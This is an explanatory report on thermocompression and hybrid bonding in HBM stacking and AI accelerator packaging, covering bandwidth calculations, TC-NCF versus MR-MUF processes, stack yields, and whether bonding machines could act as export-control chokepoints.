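# Thermocompression and hybrid bonding as chokepoints in AI chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory

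## Why do AI chips depend on bonding machines?

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train or run AI models, packaged with its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a vertical stack of DRAM dies on a base die. A die is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer, and DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers. No factory can make the stack or the finished package in one piece, so manufacturers produce the dies separately and join them with machines called bonders, which align the parts to within micrometres and connect thousands of metal contacts.

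The two most important bonding methods for AI chips are thermocompression (TC) bonding and hybrid bonding. TC bonding uses heat and pressure to join dies through tiny solder-capped contacts called microbumps. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly, without solder. Governments are interested in both because a country might be able to limit the supply of AI chips by withholding the bonding machines.

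### Why the memory has to be so fast

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor must read the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, from memory. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the processor reads 140 gigabytes (GB) for each token.

How long does that take on a current chip? NVIDIA lists its Rubin processor with 288 GB of HBM, a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, and 4 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second at 16-bit precision. Reading the weights therefore takes at least

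$$t_{\text{read}} = \frac{140 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{19.2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes/s}} \approx 7.3\ \text{ms}.$$

Each weight takes part in roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic takes

$$t_{\text{compute}} = \frac{2 \times 70 \times 10^{9}}{4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{per second}} \approx 0.035\ \text{ms}.$$

The reading takes about 200 times as long as the computing. A processor with twice the arithmetic speed would gain almost nothing on this task, while one with twice the bandwidth would run nearly twice as fast. (The 7.3 ms is a floor. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses the same formula, with a term added for the stored conversation, as a lower bound to set against measured times.)

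This is the worst case because the chip serves only one user. Operators normally serve many users in a batch, so one pass through the weights produces a token for each of them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes the trade-off with the roofline model, in which throughput cannot exceed $\min(P, B \cdot I)$. Here $P$ is peak arithmetic speed, $B$ is bandwidth, and $I$ is the number of operations per byte read. The two limits meet where $I = P/B$, which for Rubin is about 208 operations per byte. With 16-bit weights, each user in the batch adds about one operation per byte, so a batch of some 200 users would in principle keep the processor busy.

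In practice the memory fills up first. Each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the processor rereads at every token and cannot share between users. Patel and Singh put its size at 1.3 GB for a 70-billion-weight Llama model with 4,000 tokens of context, and at 42.9 GB with 128,000. Once the weights are loaded, Rubin has 148 GB left, enough for about 110 of the short conversations or three of the long ones. Operators can free memory by spreading a model over several processors or storing its weights in fewer bits, but bandwidth still limits how fast the processor can read the caches, however large the batch.

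The calculation applies to generating text. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel and reuses each weight many times, so arithmetic speed is the limit. The same is true of much of training. Limited bandwidth therefore hurts running models more than training them, but a shortage of HBM hurts both because the same accelerators do both jobs.

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis of US rules issued in December 2024, calls HBM joined to a processor the basic blueprint of all advanced AI chips. That is slightly overstated, since Patel and Singh describe designs, such as those of Cerebras and Groq, that keep weights in memory on the processor die itself. But they also report an estimate that graphics processors (GPUs), the type NVIDIA sells, still bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue. They add that the International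 Energy Agency expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

### From wafer to finished package

HBM is fast because it sends data over many lines at once. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025) reports that the current generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data lines per stack, each running at 8 to 10 gigabits per second, for a total of 2.0 to 2.6 terabytes per second. A Rubin processor has eight such stacks. The lines have to leave a stack only 11 to 13 mm along a side, so a single layer of wiring would have five or six micrometres for each line. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires that fine, so the memory has to sit millimetres from the processor on a special wiring layer, and the parts have to be bonded together.

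The steps run in this order:

| Step | What happens | Bonder used |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafer | The memory maker builds the circuits and the vertical copper connections | None |
| Thinning | The wafer goes onto a carrier, and a grinder removes silicon from its back | Temporary wafer bonder |
| Stacking | Dies go one by one onto a base die | TC bonder; perhaps hybrid bonder later |
| Stack test | The memory maker checks each finished stack | None |
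| Chip on interposer | Processor and HBM go side by side onto a shared wiring layer | Flip-chip or TC bonder |
| Assembly on substrate | The joined unit goes onto the board-like base of the package | Flip-chip or TC bonder |
| Final tests | The packaging firm checks the whole package | None |

Most of the work on an HBM die is ordinary memory manufacturing. Applied Materials' *HBM*, an article from about 2024 by a company that sells much of the equipment, counts around 700 process steps for a conventional DRAM wafer and only about 19 more for HBM. In ten of the extra steps, the manufacturer etches narrow holes into the front of the wafer, lines them with an insulator and fills them with metal to make through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical connections that link the layers of the stack. In the other nine, the manufacturer exposes the TSVs on the back of the wafer and adds contacts to them.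 An HBM4 stack has more than 20,000 TSVs and 16,148 microbumps at its base, according to figures from the Korean memory maker SK hynix in ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

The TSVs do not reach all the way through the wafer, so the manufacturer grinds away the back until they are exposed. In a stack of sixteen, each die is 20 to 25 micrometres thick, according to Hsu, because the whole stack must fit within 775 micrometres. A wafer that thin needs support, so before grinding, a temporary wafer bonder glues it to a rigid carrier that is later removed. The export debate is mostly about the different machines that bond dies permanently.

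Stacking increases the number of bonds. A 36 GB stack contains twelve DRAM dies of 3 GB each. A Rubin processor has eight stacks, or 96 dies, and each die has to be picked up, aligned and joined. An NVIDIA rack with 72 of these processors contains 6,912 dies. The three large HBM makers differ in when they apply heat and how they fill the gaps between dies, but according to Hsu, all of them use TC bonding for their twelve-high stacks.

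The memory maker then tests each stack before shipping it, because a bad stack is hard to replace once it is in a package, and the processor and other stacks are lost with it. If 1% of stacks were faulty and none were tested, about 8% of eight-stack packages would fail. HBM is also expensive. CSIS cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, that it makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an NVIDIA AI chip.

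The next step is 2.5D packaging, which places processor and memory side by side on a shared wiring layer called an interposer. The dominant version is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, named for the order of its steps. According to WikiChip, the manufacturer attaches the chips to the interposer wafer through microbumps, thins that wafer to expose the interposer's own TSVs, adds larger solder bumps, cuts the units apart and bonds each to a package substrate. TSMC's *CoWoS* lists three kinds of interposer: one of solid silicon, one of polymer and copper, and one that embeds small silicon bridges where the wiring must be densest. TSMC recommends the last two for packages above about 2,700 mm².

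It is less clear which type of bonder is used for processor packaging than for HBM. Dylan Patel (2022) wrote that Intel had bet on thermocompression (TC) for its packaging and that TSMC had not followed. Counterpoint Research, in about 2023, called TC bonding the most used method for joining chips to a silicon interposer. Reports from one supplier, ASMPT, suggest that both TC and flip-chip bonders, which are simpler and cheaper, are now in use. Its *Group Performance at a Glance* (2026) reports sales of flip-chip bonders for 2.5D AI packages, deliveries of fine-pitch TC bonders to "the leading advanced logic customer" for chip-to-wafer work, and an order in July 2026 for more than 50 TC bonders that put joined chips onto substrates. A company's results announcement is not a neutral survey, but deliveries and orders are stronger evidence than an analyst's impression from 2022. Most likely,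 thermocompression has been spreading into processor packaging as packages get larger, without replacing flip-chip bonders. If so, processor packaging depends less on any one type of bonder than memory stacking does.

Packaging firms test wafers, half-assembled units and finished packages, and are moving more of this effort to the early stages so that only good dies go into a package, according to Saroha's *Heterogeneous integration at scale* (2026). Losses at TSMC's stage are now small. TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) relays a TSMC executive's statement that yield, the share of units that work, consistently exceeds 98% on its large packages.

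### What would make a bonder a chokepoint

An accelerator cannot exist without bonding, then. It does not follow that anyone could control AI chips by controlling bonders. Accelerators also need solder, clean water and cardboard boxes, and nobody proposes to govern AI through those. An input is a chokepoint if it passes four tests:

- Only a few firms supply it.
- Its users cannot soon replace it with something else, or make it themselves.
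- Output of the final product falls when they cannot get it.
- Authorities can detect a sale and refuse it.

The tests draw on an argument about AI chips. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* argues that computing power is suited to regulation because large amounts of it are hard to acquire unnoticed, chips are physical goods that a government can keep from particular buyers, and very few companies can produce what goes into them. These reasons may not apply to bonders.

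HBM is itself a chokepoint. Three companies (SK hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate the market, most accelerators have no ready alternative to HBM, and an accelerator maker that runs out of it stops shipping. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024.

An accelerator maker uses up HBM with every unit it sells, so a cut-off reduces output as soon as stocks run down. A bonder works for years, so a factory that cannot buy more can keep using the ones it has, and a cut-off at first limits only its growth. When the output test is applied to bonders, "output falls" therefore has to mean that output falls below what it would otherwise have been. The size of that gap depends on how many machines are already in place and how fast the factory planned to expand.

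The replacement test can also have different results for different machines. A memory maker that couldn't get a hybrid bonder might use thermocompression for another generation. A packaging firm that couldn't get a TC bonder might use a flip-chip bonder on some products. In those cases, the missing machine would not be a chokepoint by itself, even if few firms made it.

The record for other chipmaking equipment suggests that illicit sales of bonders would be hard to detect, even though bonders are large, specialised machines with a small market. Saroha puts 2025 sales at about $850 million for TC bonders and about $150 million for die-to-wafer hybrid bonders. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had kept obtaining restricted US tools through shell companies and partner firms.

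### Two different aims

People who propose controls on bonders may want to reduce the number of AI chips that China can make, or to slow AI development everywhere, including in the United States.

Existing US policy pursues the first aim. CSIS describes the policy's purposes as cutting China off from advanced AI chips, preventing it from obtaining or making alternatives, and limiting the harm to US industry by allowing less advanced sales to continue. Bonders matter to the second purpose because a Chinese accelerator firm that cannot import advanced HBM needs a domestic supplier, and that supplier needs machines to stack the dies. Factories in South Korea and Taiwan can keep buying bonders without undermining this aim. Success depends on how many bonders China already has and whether Chinese toolmakers can build more.

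Slowing AI everywhere would mean refusing to sell bonding machines to the world's largest buyers, including SK hynix, Samsung, Micron and TSMC. A shortage only in China would not be enough, and a ban on sales to China might even shorten the wait for other buyers. The largest buyers also start from a much stronger position than Chinese firms. TSMC has nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years, according to the same executive, and the bonders installed for that expansion would keep running after a ban on new ones. Governments that host the toolmakers would have to give up some of their industry's best sales, and they could not cite a rival as the reason.

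So the answer may well differ between the two aims. A control could hold back Chinese HBM production for years while barely affecting the world's supply of accelerators. A worldwide freeze on new bonders could greatly reduce the leading manufacturers' planned growth, but it could also narrow China's disadvantage if Chinese toolmakers did not take part.

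## How does thermocompression bonding stack memory dies?

A TC bonder uses a heated tool called the bond head to build a stack one die at a time, repeating the same cycle twelve times for a twelve-high stack. The principle hasn't changed in ten years, but dies have become thinner and contacts smaller, so a machine that stacked older memory well may not be good enough for the next generation. How far older machines fall short helps determine how much a ban on new bonders would hurt.

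### One bonding cycle

The microbumps are short copper pillars capped with tin-silver solder. They stick out from one die and meet flat copper pads on the back of the next. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes a test stack built to resemble HBM, with bumps 20 micrometres (µm) wide at a pitch of 40 µm. Pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring contacts, so the gaps between these bumps were 20 µm.

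A typical cycle runs as follows:

1. The bond head picks up a die by suction, with the bumps facing down.
2. The machine deals with oxide. Copper and solder oxidise in air, and molten solder does not stick to an oxidised surface. The usual remedy is flux, a chemical that removes the oxide. The head can dip the bumps in flux, or the machine can coat the surface below.
3. Cameras locate marks on both dies, and the machine corrects the position and angle.
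4. The head presses the die down and heats it past the melting point of the solder, about 220 °C.
5. The head cools, the solder hardens, and the head lets go and returns for the next die.

Much of the time goes on heating and cooling. For every die, the head has to heat past the solder's melting point, pull back slightly while the solder is liquid to set the height of the joint, and then cool down before it can pick up another die. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel and ASM look to TCB* gives heating rates above 100 °C per second and cooling rates above 50 °C per second. At those rates, heating and cooling by 160 °C takes just under five seconds. Older machines took longer. *High productivity thermo compression flip chip bonding* puts the temperature cycle of machines on sale when it was published at 7 to 15 seconds, and presents a head that heats at over 200 °C per second. The cycle repeats for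 every die, and Garrou (2016), in *IFTLE 298 IME 20um Pitch Thermo Compression Copper Pillar Bonding*, cites more than 22 hours for one wafer of 1,440 four-die stacks.

How hard does the head press? Lee (2017), in *Effect of Wafer Level Underfill on the Microbump Reliability*, stacked four dies, each 50 µm thick, at 260 °C and a pressure of 0.753 megapascals. The dies were 5.1 mm square, so the force was

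$$F = 0.753 \times 10^{6}\ \text{Pa} \times (5.1 \times 10^{-3}\ \text{m})^2 \approx 20\ \text{N},$$

roughly the weight of two litres of water. An HBM die is larger. At the same pressure, a die of 10.5 by 9.5 mm needs about 75 N. Current machines have force to spare: ASMPT's FIREBIRD bonders cover 0.1 to 300 N and reach 400 °C, according to the company's chief scientific officer, Eitan, in *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*. The difficulty is to apply the force evenly to a very thin die without cracking it.

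Toolmakers advertise placement accuracy more than any other specification. DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor's list of bonders from the Korean toolmaker Hanmi Semiconductor, gives 2 µm at three standard deviations for two models. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on the target, about 99.7% of dies land within 2 µm of it. An error of 2 µm is a tenth of the width of a 20 µm bump.

### Film or molding compound

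The solder joints are fragile, and air in the narrow gaps around them would trap heat, so the manufacturer fills the gaps with a polymer. The three large HBM makers do this in two ways, and the choice determines how much of the process the bonder performs.

In TC-NCF (thermocompression with non-conductive film), the filler goes on before bonding. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Novel method for NCF flow simulation in HBM thermal compression bonding process*, describe how the manufacturer laminates a film over the bumps, bonds the dies with heat and pressure, and then molds a compound around the stack. In a single press, the film has to soften, flow around the bumps and harden while the solder melts and joins. Do, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages*, warn that a film that flows poorly leaves voids or traps filler particles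 around the bumps. The manufacturer therefore has to tune the film's viscosity and curing together with the machine's pressure and heating.

MR-MUF (mass reflow with molded underfill) separates these jobs. *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, a paper by Lee, Park and other engineers at SK hynix, describes the sequence for an eight-high stack. The bonder dips each die in flux and places it. Heating the whole wafer of stacks then melts the solder in every layer at the same time. Last, liquid molding compound fills the 15 µm gaps between the dies.

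SK hynix has used MR-MUF since 2019. TrendForce reported in 2025 that Samsung and Micron use TC-NCF. SK hynix told investors it will keep MR-MUF for sixteen-high stacks of HBM4 and its successor, HBM4E, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix May Stick With MR-MUF for HBM4 16-High* (2026). The evidence on Samsung and Micron is older, but in an outlook republished by TechPowerUp, TrendForce expected all three firms to keep their existing methods for twelve-high HBM4.

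MR-MUF seems to be better at removing heat. Lee and colleagues ran eight-high stacks of both kinds under the same conditions and found that the memory dies in the MR-MUF stack were 14 °C cooler on average. They attribute the difference to MR-MUF having room for more metal bumps, which conduct heat much better than polymer. In the film process, extra bumps require more force, which cracks thin dies. SK hynix claims that MR-MUF allows up to four times as many dummy bumps, which carry heat but no signal. The company has an interest in this comparison, but Eitan, whose employer is promoting an alternative to both methods, also ranks MR-MUF above the film process on heat.

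ServeTheHome's live notes on a 2026 SK hynix talk reverse this comparison, listing TC-NCF as better at removing heat and MR-MUF as better at coping with warped dies. They also list high productivity as a strength of TC-NCF, while Eitan lists low throughput as one of its drawbacks. The most likely explanation is a transcription error, since swapping the notes' two columns would remove all of these conflicts. In any case, the measured 14 °C is better evidence than the notes.

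TC-NCF handles warpage better than MR-MUF because the bond head holds each die flat until its solder is solid. In MR-MUF, nothing holds the dies flat when the solder melts, so a curved die can lift some of its bumps off their pads. Lee and colleagues call this one of the riskiest parts of the process. In their tests, every joint formed as long as the dies bent by no more than 20 µm in either direction at 220 °C.

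Changing the order in which the bonder placed the dies widened the limit to 30 µm. Neighbouring dies on a wafer tend to bend the same way, so a machine that finishes one stack before starting the next puts similar dies on top of each other, and their curvature adds up. When the machine placed one layer across the whole wafer before starting the next layer, each stack got a mixture of dies, and the bends partly cancelled out.

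### Why MR-MUF still needs a precise bonder

Although most of the soldering in MR-MUF happens in an oven, the stacks that AI chips now use need more than a simple pick-and-place machine. Molten solder can pull a slightly misplaced die towards its pads, but it cannot correct the position of a die whose bumps sit between two pads or touch the wrong pads. After the reflow, the joints are buried and the manufacturer cannot move a die.

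Thinner dies have also made SK hynix's process more like thermocompression. For its twelve-layer HBM3 in 2023, the company needed dies 40% thinner than in the eight-layer version, and they warped. SK hynix responded with Advanced MR-MUF, in which, by its description, each die receives a brief burst of high heat as it lands. This fuses the die's bumps to the pads below and holds it flat until the main reflow. The bonder therefore has to heat each die as well as place it, and a die fixed in the wrong position will probably stay there.

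A memory maker that chooses MR-MUF still needs TC bonders. SK hynix ordered seven from ASMPT in November 2025, according to TrendForce, which had earlier reported that Hanmi's machines work with both MR-MUF and the film process. But MR-MUF lets a memory maker get more stacks from each machine, because the head doesn't have to wait for a film to flow and harden on every die. It may also pay less per machine. TrendForce cites a Korean report that the high pressure in Micron's film process raises the cost of its equipment.

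### The yield of a stack

Suppose that each bond succeeds with probability $p$, that failures are independent, and that one failed bond ruins the stack. A stack with $n$ bonds then works with probability

$$Y = p^{n}.$$

An eight-high stack has eight bonds, because the lowest memory die is also bonded to the base die. The table compares a bonder that fails once in a hundred bonds with one that fails once in a thousand. Its last two columns show how many memory dies the manufacturer loses per good stack if it finds faults only after completing each stack.

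| Dies in stack | Yield at p = 0.99 | Yield at p = 0.999 | Dies lost per good stack at p = 0.99 | Dies lost per good stack at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.3% | 99.2% | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 88.6% | 98.8% | 1.54 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 98.4% | 2.79 | 0.26 |

Doubling the height roughly doubles the share of stacks that fail, and each failure wastes twice as many dies. The loss per good stack is therefore about $n^2(1-p)$ and rises fourfold.

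The table is generous to older machines because it keeps $p$ constant. A taller stack needs thinner dies, and newer memory has more and smaller bumps, so the same bonder is likely to make more mistakes on it. Take a machine with $p = 0.995$ on eight-high stacks, which gives a yield of 96%. If $p$ stayed the same, sixteen-high stacks would come out at 92%. If thinner dies pushed $p$ down to 0.98, the yield would be 72%, and the manufacturer would use up 22 dies for each good stack of sixteen. (These values of $p$ are illustrative. Memory makers do not publish yields by machine.)

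A yield of 72% would be a commercial failure for a company competing with one at 98%, but it would not stop production. A Chinese memory maker with no access to foreign HBM, guaranteed customers and state support might accept that yield, even though it would get about a quarter fewer stacks from the same number of dies. So controls that leave a country with older bonders may raise the cost of its HBM and waste its DRAM without cutting off supply.

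High values of $p$ are hard to reach because each bond consists of thousands of joints. If a die had 16,000 contacts and all of them had to work, $p = 0.999$ would allow only one bad contact in about 16 million. But failures cluster, since a tilted or warped die spoils many contacts at once. They also vary between layers. Lee and colleagues found unjoined bumps mainly at the bottom and top layers, where dies of different thickness or type meet. The formula is therefore a rough guide, and it fits MR-MUF less well than TC-NCF because MR-MUF reflows all the layers together.

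Yield figures miss some damage. Lee, who repeatedly cycled a four-die stack between −55 and 125 °C, also simulated how long the joints would last with dies of different thicknesses. Thinning the dies from 100 µm to 40 µm shortened the predicted life of the second layer of joints from 1,453 cycles to 1,029. Sixteen-high HBM uses even thinner dies. Bonding each new die in his process also reheated the joints beneath it, and a layer of nickel-tin compound in them was thicker after the fourth die. Too much of this compound can make a joint brittle.

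### What newer TC bonders change

Toolmakers want above all to get rid of flux, because it leaves a residue that becomes harder to wash out as the gaps get narrower. According to a Kulicke & Soffa article in Chip Scale Review (2020), the residue is a severe threat to reliability, and a resulting fault can stay hidden until the chip goes onto a circuit board.

Fluxless bonders remove the oxide inside the machine just before the dies touch. Kulicke & Soffa uses formic acid vapour, which turns the oxide into a metal salt that must break down into gases. ASMPT uses a plasma whose hydrogen reacts with the oxygen to form water vapour. Eitan, who is criticising a competitor's product, argues that the acid can leave salt crystals behind and so requires an extra cleaning step. However, the chemistry he describes allows the salt to decompose completely under the right conditions.

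Estimates of how soon memory makers will need fluxless bonding differ, and most come from people who sell it. *No Flux Thermocompression Bonding* (Abdilla, Kainz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the toolmaker Besi and the Belgian research centre imec, argues that neither flux dipping nor film is suitable for pitches below 20 µm, but Eitan says film can handle finer pitches. SK hynix puts the limit of MR-MUF at 18 µm, according to ServeTheHome. I-Connect007 reports that Kulicke & Soffa has demonstrated a fluxless machine at about 12 µm, and Eitan expects ASMPT's to go below 10 µm.

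A more informative test came from a customer, SK hynix, which evaluated fluxless bonding in late 2025 for its entire production of sixteen-high HBM4. The results fell short of its expectations, and it kept Advanced MR-MUF because of performance and cost, according to a Korean report relayed by TrendForce. In January 2026, the company showed a sixteen-high HBM4 stack made with that method, using dies 30 µm thick. It still regards new methods as unavoidable above twenty layers. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) also credits looser height limits with keeping HBM4 on microbumps.

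ASMPT has used its plasma process to make its own sixteen-high sample with an unnamed HBM supplier. Eitan promises placement within 0.8 µm for this application, compared with the 2 µm that used to be normal. One sample shows that the process can work but gives little information about $p$.

Hanmi's machines have changed more gradually. The later models on DKSH's list have four bond heads, a low-force mode and an optional accuracy of 1.5 µm. Hanmi launched its TC Bonder 4 for HBM4 in May 2025. Evertiq's *Hanmi Semiconductor launches TC Bonder 4 for HBM4* (2025) reports that Hanmi's chairman claimed much better productivity and precision than competitors offer, but this comes from the seller and is not a measurement.

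The next model, the Wide TC Bonder, is for larger dies and will offer fluxless bonding as an option. A wider die has room for more vertical connections and data lines, so memory makers can add bandwidth and capacity with less power than a taller stack would need (ZDNet Korea, 2026). A wider die also needs more force. At the pressure Lee used, a die that filled HBM4's footprint of 12.8 by 11 mm would need about 106 N, compared with 75 N for the HBM3 die. The bonder's head has to spread this force and its heat evenly over the larger area.

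Hanmi markets its Wide TC Bonder for HBM5 and HBM6, to fill the gap left by delays to hybrid bonding. In February 2026, it planned to launch the machine in the second half of the year. By October, the launch had moved to 2027, according to Chiang (2026), in *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*. A ban on this model today would therefore not reduce current production.

The gap between generations looks fairly small for HBM4, at least for a maker that already owns the bonders used for twelve-high HBM3E. It is probably larger for a maker whose machines date from the eight-high era, and it will grow for all makers once stacks exceed twenty layers or pitches drop below about 18 µm.

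### Thermocompression for processors

Processor makers took up TC bonding for a different reason. Intel introduced it into volume production in 2014, as Garrou (2015), in *IFTLE 247 ECTC part 3*, recounts, because thin dies and the thin organic boards beneath them warped in the reflow oven. The two materials also expand by different amounts. Silicon grows by about 3 parts per million per degree and a typical organic substrate by about 15. If both warm up by 200 °C, a contact 15 mm from the centre of the die moves out of line by

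$$(15 - 3) \times 10^{-6} \times 200 \times 15\ \text{mm} = 0.036\ \text{mm},$$

or 36 µm, which is almost the full pitch of the memory test stack. A TC bonder avoids much of this by keeping the substrate at around 140 °C and heating only the die, too briefly for much heat to spread.

A silicon interposer expands at the same rate as the dies on it, so this argument is much weaker there. That may be why TSMC managed for so long with flip-chip bonders and reflow ovens. But SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3* attributes the high failure rate of AMD's Fiji graphics processors, an early interposer product, to imperfect bonds, and adds that packaging firms have since reduced the problem but not eliminated it. The partly polymer interposers that TSMC recommends for its largest packages bring back the mismatch in expansion, which could be one reason for the recent orders of TC bonders.

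The interposer also needs far fewer bonds. A package with one processor die and eight HBM stacks needs nine, compared with 96 inside the stacks. A packaging firm can therefore use a slower machine, though each mistake costs far more.

Hanmi now sells three TC bonders and two flip-chip bonders for this work, and has supplied four of the five models to chipmakers and packaging firms for volume production since late 2025, according to *한미반도체, HBM TC본더 넘어 2.5D 패키징 공략 본격화* (조, 2026). Customers can choose either type to suit their product. Memory makers stacking twelve or more thin dies have no similar choice among the tools now used in volume production.

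## How does hybrid bonding work, and when will memory need it?

In hybrid bonding, each die has copper pads set into a flat layer of insulator, usually silicon oxide. When two dies meet face to face, the insulator layers stick together and the copper pads later fuse, leaving no gap between the dies. Chipmakers already use the method in volume for processors. Memory makers do not, and they have postponed their expected start date several times. Until they use it to make HBM in volume, a ban on hybrid bonders cannot reduce HBM output.

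### Polish, contact and heat

The manufacturer first polishes the surface with a chemical slurry and a rotating pad, a step called chemical-mechanical planarization (CMP). According to Tom's Hardware, the polished insulator can vary in height by no more than about 0.2 nanometres (nm), roughly the width of an atom. A microbump joint tolerates height differences thousands of times larger because molten solder fills the gaps.

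The polishing also has to leave the copper pads a few nanometres below the insulator, because copper expands much more than oxide when it gets hot. A pad 1 µm thick, heated from 25 to 300 °C, grows by about

$$17 \times 10^{-6} \times 275 \times 1000\ \text{nm} \approx 4.7\ \text{nm},$$

so two facing pads can close a gap of about 9 nm. (They can close slightly more in practice, since the oxide around the copper stops it from growing sideways.) If the polishing removes too much copper, a fault called dishing, the pads never meet. If it removes too little, the pads touch first and hold the oxide surfaces apart. The manufacturer has to stay within this window of a few nanometres for every pad on the wafer.

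A plasma then makes the oxide reactive. A rinse with pure water removes loose particles and leaves a film of hydroxyl groups. These groups, each an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom, attract the same groups on another surface. The bonder lines up the two parts and brings them into contact at room temperature, and weak forces between molecules hold them together.

Finally, an oven heats the bonded parts to between 200 and 300 °C, a step called annealing. The heat turns the weak attraction between the oxide layers into strong chemical bonds. The copper pads swell until they touch, and atoms then move across the boundary until each pair is one piece of metal. The oven can take many parts at once, so annealing does not slow down the bonder.

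At a conference in August, Jaesik Lee, who heads package engineering at SK hynix America, said this process is very simple but "really challenging" in practice (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, attributes the delay in memory to two of the steps, polishing and heating. Long heating is riskier for DRAM than for a processor because it can make memory cells lose their charge faster.

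### Why one particle spoils thousands of contacts

A stiff die cannot wrap itself tightly around a speck of dust. It bends over the speck like a tent over a pole and leaves an unbonded circle around it. The standard equation for a bending plate gives the radius of that circle as

$$R = \left(\frac{2\,E\,t^{3}h^{2}}{3\,W}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $E$ is the stiffness of silicon (about 150 gigapascals), $t$ is the thickness of the die, $h$ is the height of the particle, and $W$ is the energy with which the surfaces attract each other at first contact, here taken as 0.1 joules per square metre. For a die 30 µm thick and a particle half a micrometre high, $R$ is about 0.29 mm. At a pitch of 9 µm, the circle contains some 3,200 contacts. At 6 µm, it contains about 7,200.

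These rough numbers assume that only the upper die bends. For a full wafer 775 µm thick, the same particle causes damage with a radius of about 3.3 mm, which can cover most of a small die. In a microbump stack, it would probably do no harm, because the gap is already several micrometres high and the filler flows around the particle.

Routine packaging steps, such as sawing wafers into dies, produce particles. Testing does too, because the probes scratch the pads, and this is a problem for memory makers, who want to test every die before bonding it. Pax Wang of the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC said in Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* that his company tests between steps and then polishes the surface again to repair it. Each extra polish risks leaving the copper outside the required window.

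A hybrid bonding line therefore needs much more than a bonder. Kinex, which Applied Materials and the Dutch toolmaker Besi launched in late 2025, combines surface preparation, bonding and measurement in one machine. Samsung has begun bringing in ultrasound and X-ray equipment to detect voids in finished bonds, according to TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026).

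### Single dies or whole wafers

A manufacturer can place dies one by one on a wafer, or bond two whole wafers and cut them up afterwards. The pitches in this comparison are the best that researchers showed at a packaging conference in May 2026. All the figures come from Tom's Hardware.

| | Die-to-wafer | Wafer-to-wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Finest pitch | 1 µm (CEA-Leti, a French institute) | 0.2 µm (imec and the toolmaker EV Group) |
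| Speed | About 1,600 to 2,000 dies per hour per machine | One alignment for a whole pair of wafers |
| Faulty dies | The manufacturer leaves them out | They go into the stack with the good ones |
| Die sizes | Can differ | Must match |

Wafer-to-wafer bonding is faster and more precise, but faulty dies make it a poor fit for tall stacks. Suppose 90% of the dies on each wafer work. Joining two wafers gives 81% good pairs, which may be acceptable for a cheap product. Joining sixteen gives $0.9^{16}$, or 19%, good stacks. Even if 99% of the dies work, only 85% of the stacks are good, before counting bonding errors. HBM makers can repair some faults with spare circuits, but plans for hybrid-bonded HBM still mostly use die-to-wafer bonding.

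Hybrid bonding does not look slow compared with thermocompression (TC) bonding. The makers of Kinex cite about 1,600 placements an hour, and Besi rates its own Chameo machines at nearly 2,000. At 2,000 an hour, one machine working twenty hours a day could place 40,000 dies a day, enough for 2,000 stacks of twenty. A TC bonder that spends five seconds heating and cooling each die can place at most 720 an hour with each head. The hybrid bonder figures are sellers' ratings, however, and the machines probably run more slowly when placing dies at their highest accuracy. Besi wants its next generation to place dies within 50 nm, one-fortieth of the 2 µm that was normal for TC bonders.

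### Where chipmakers already use it

Processor makers adopted hybrid bonding to get more connections between dies. A square grid of contacts fits about 1,100 per square millimetre at a pitch of 30 µm and nearly 28,000 at 6 µm. With that many connections, a designer can move a processor's cache, its fast local memory, onto a separate die and use it almost as if it were still part of the processor.

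TSMC is the largest user. The pitch of its version, SoIC (System on Integrated Chips), shrank from 9 µm in 2023 to 6 µm in 2025, and the company plans to reach 4.5 µm by 2029. AMD's 3D V-Cache processors, which have an extra cache die, were among the first products to use SoIC. AMD also uses it in its MI300 AI accelerator. TSMC first bonds the compute dies to the input/output dies, then places the result beside HBM in an ordinary CoWoS package. Hybrid bonding is therefore already part of the AI chip supply, but only on the processor side. TrendForce estimated that SoIC capacity was roughly doubling each year from a few thousand wafers a month in 2024.

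Intel began shipping Clearwater Forest, a general-purpose server processor with hybrid bonds at a pitch of 9 µm, in the first half of 2026. It isn't an AI accelerator, but it shows that TSMC isn't the only company able to do hybrid bonding in volume.

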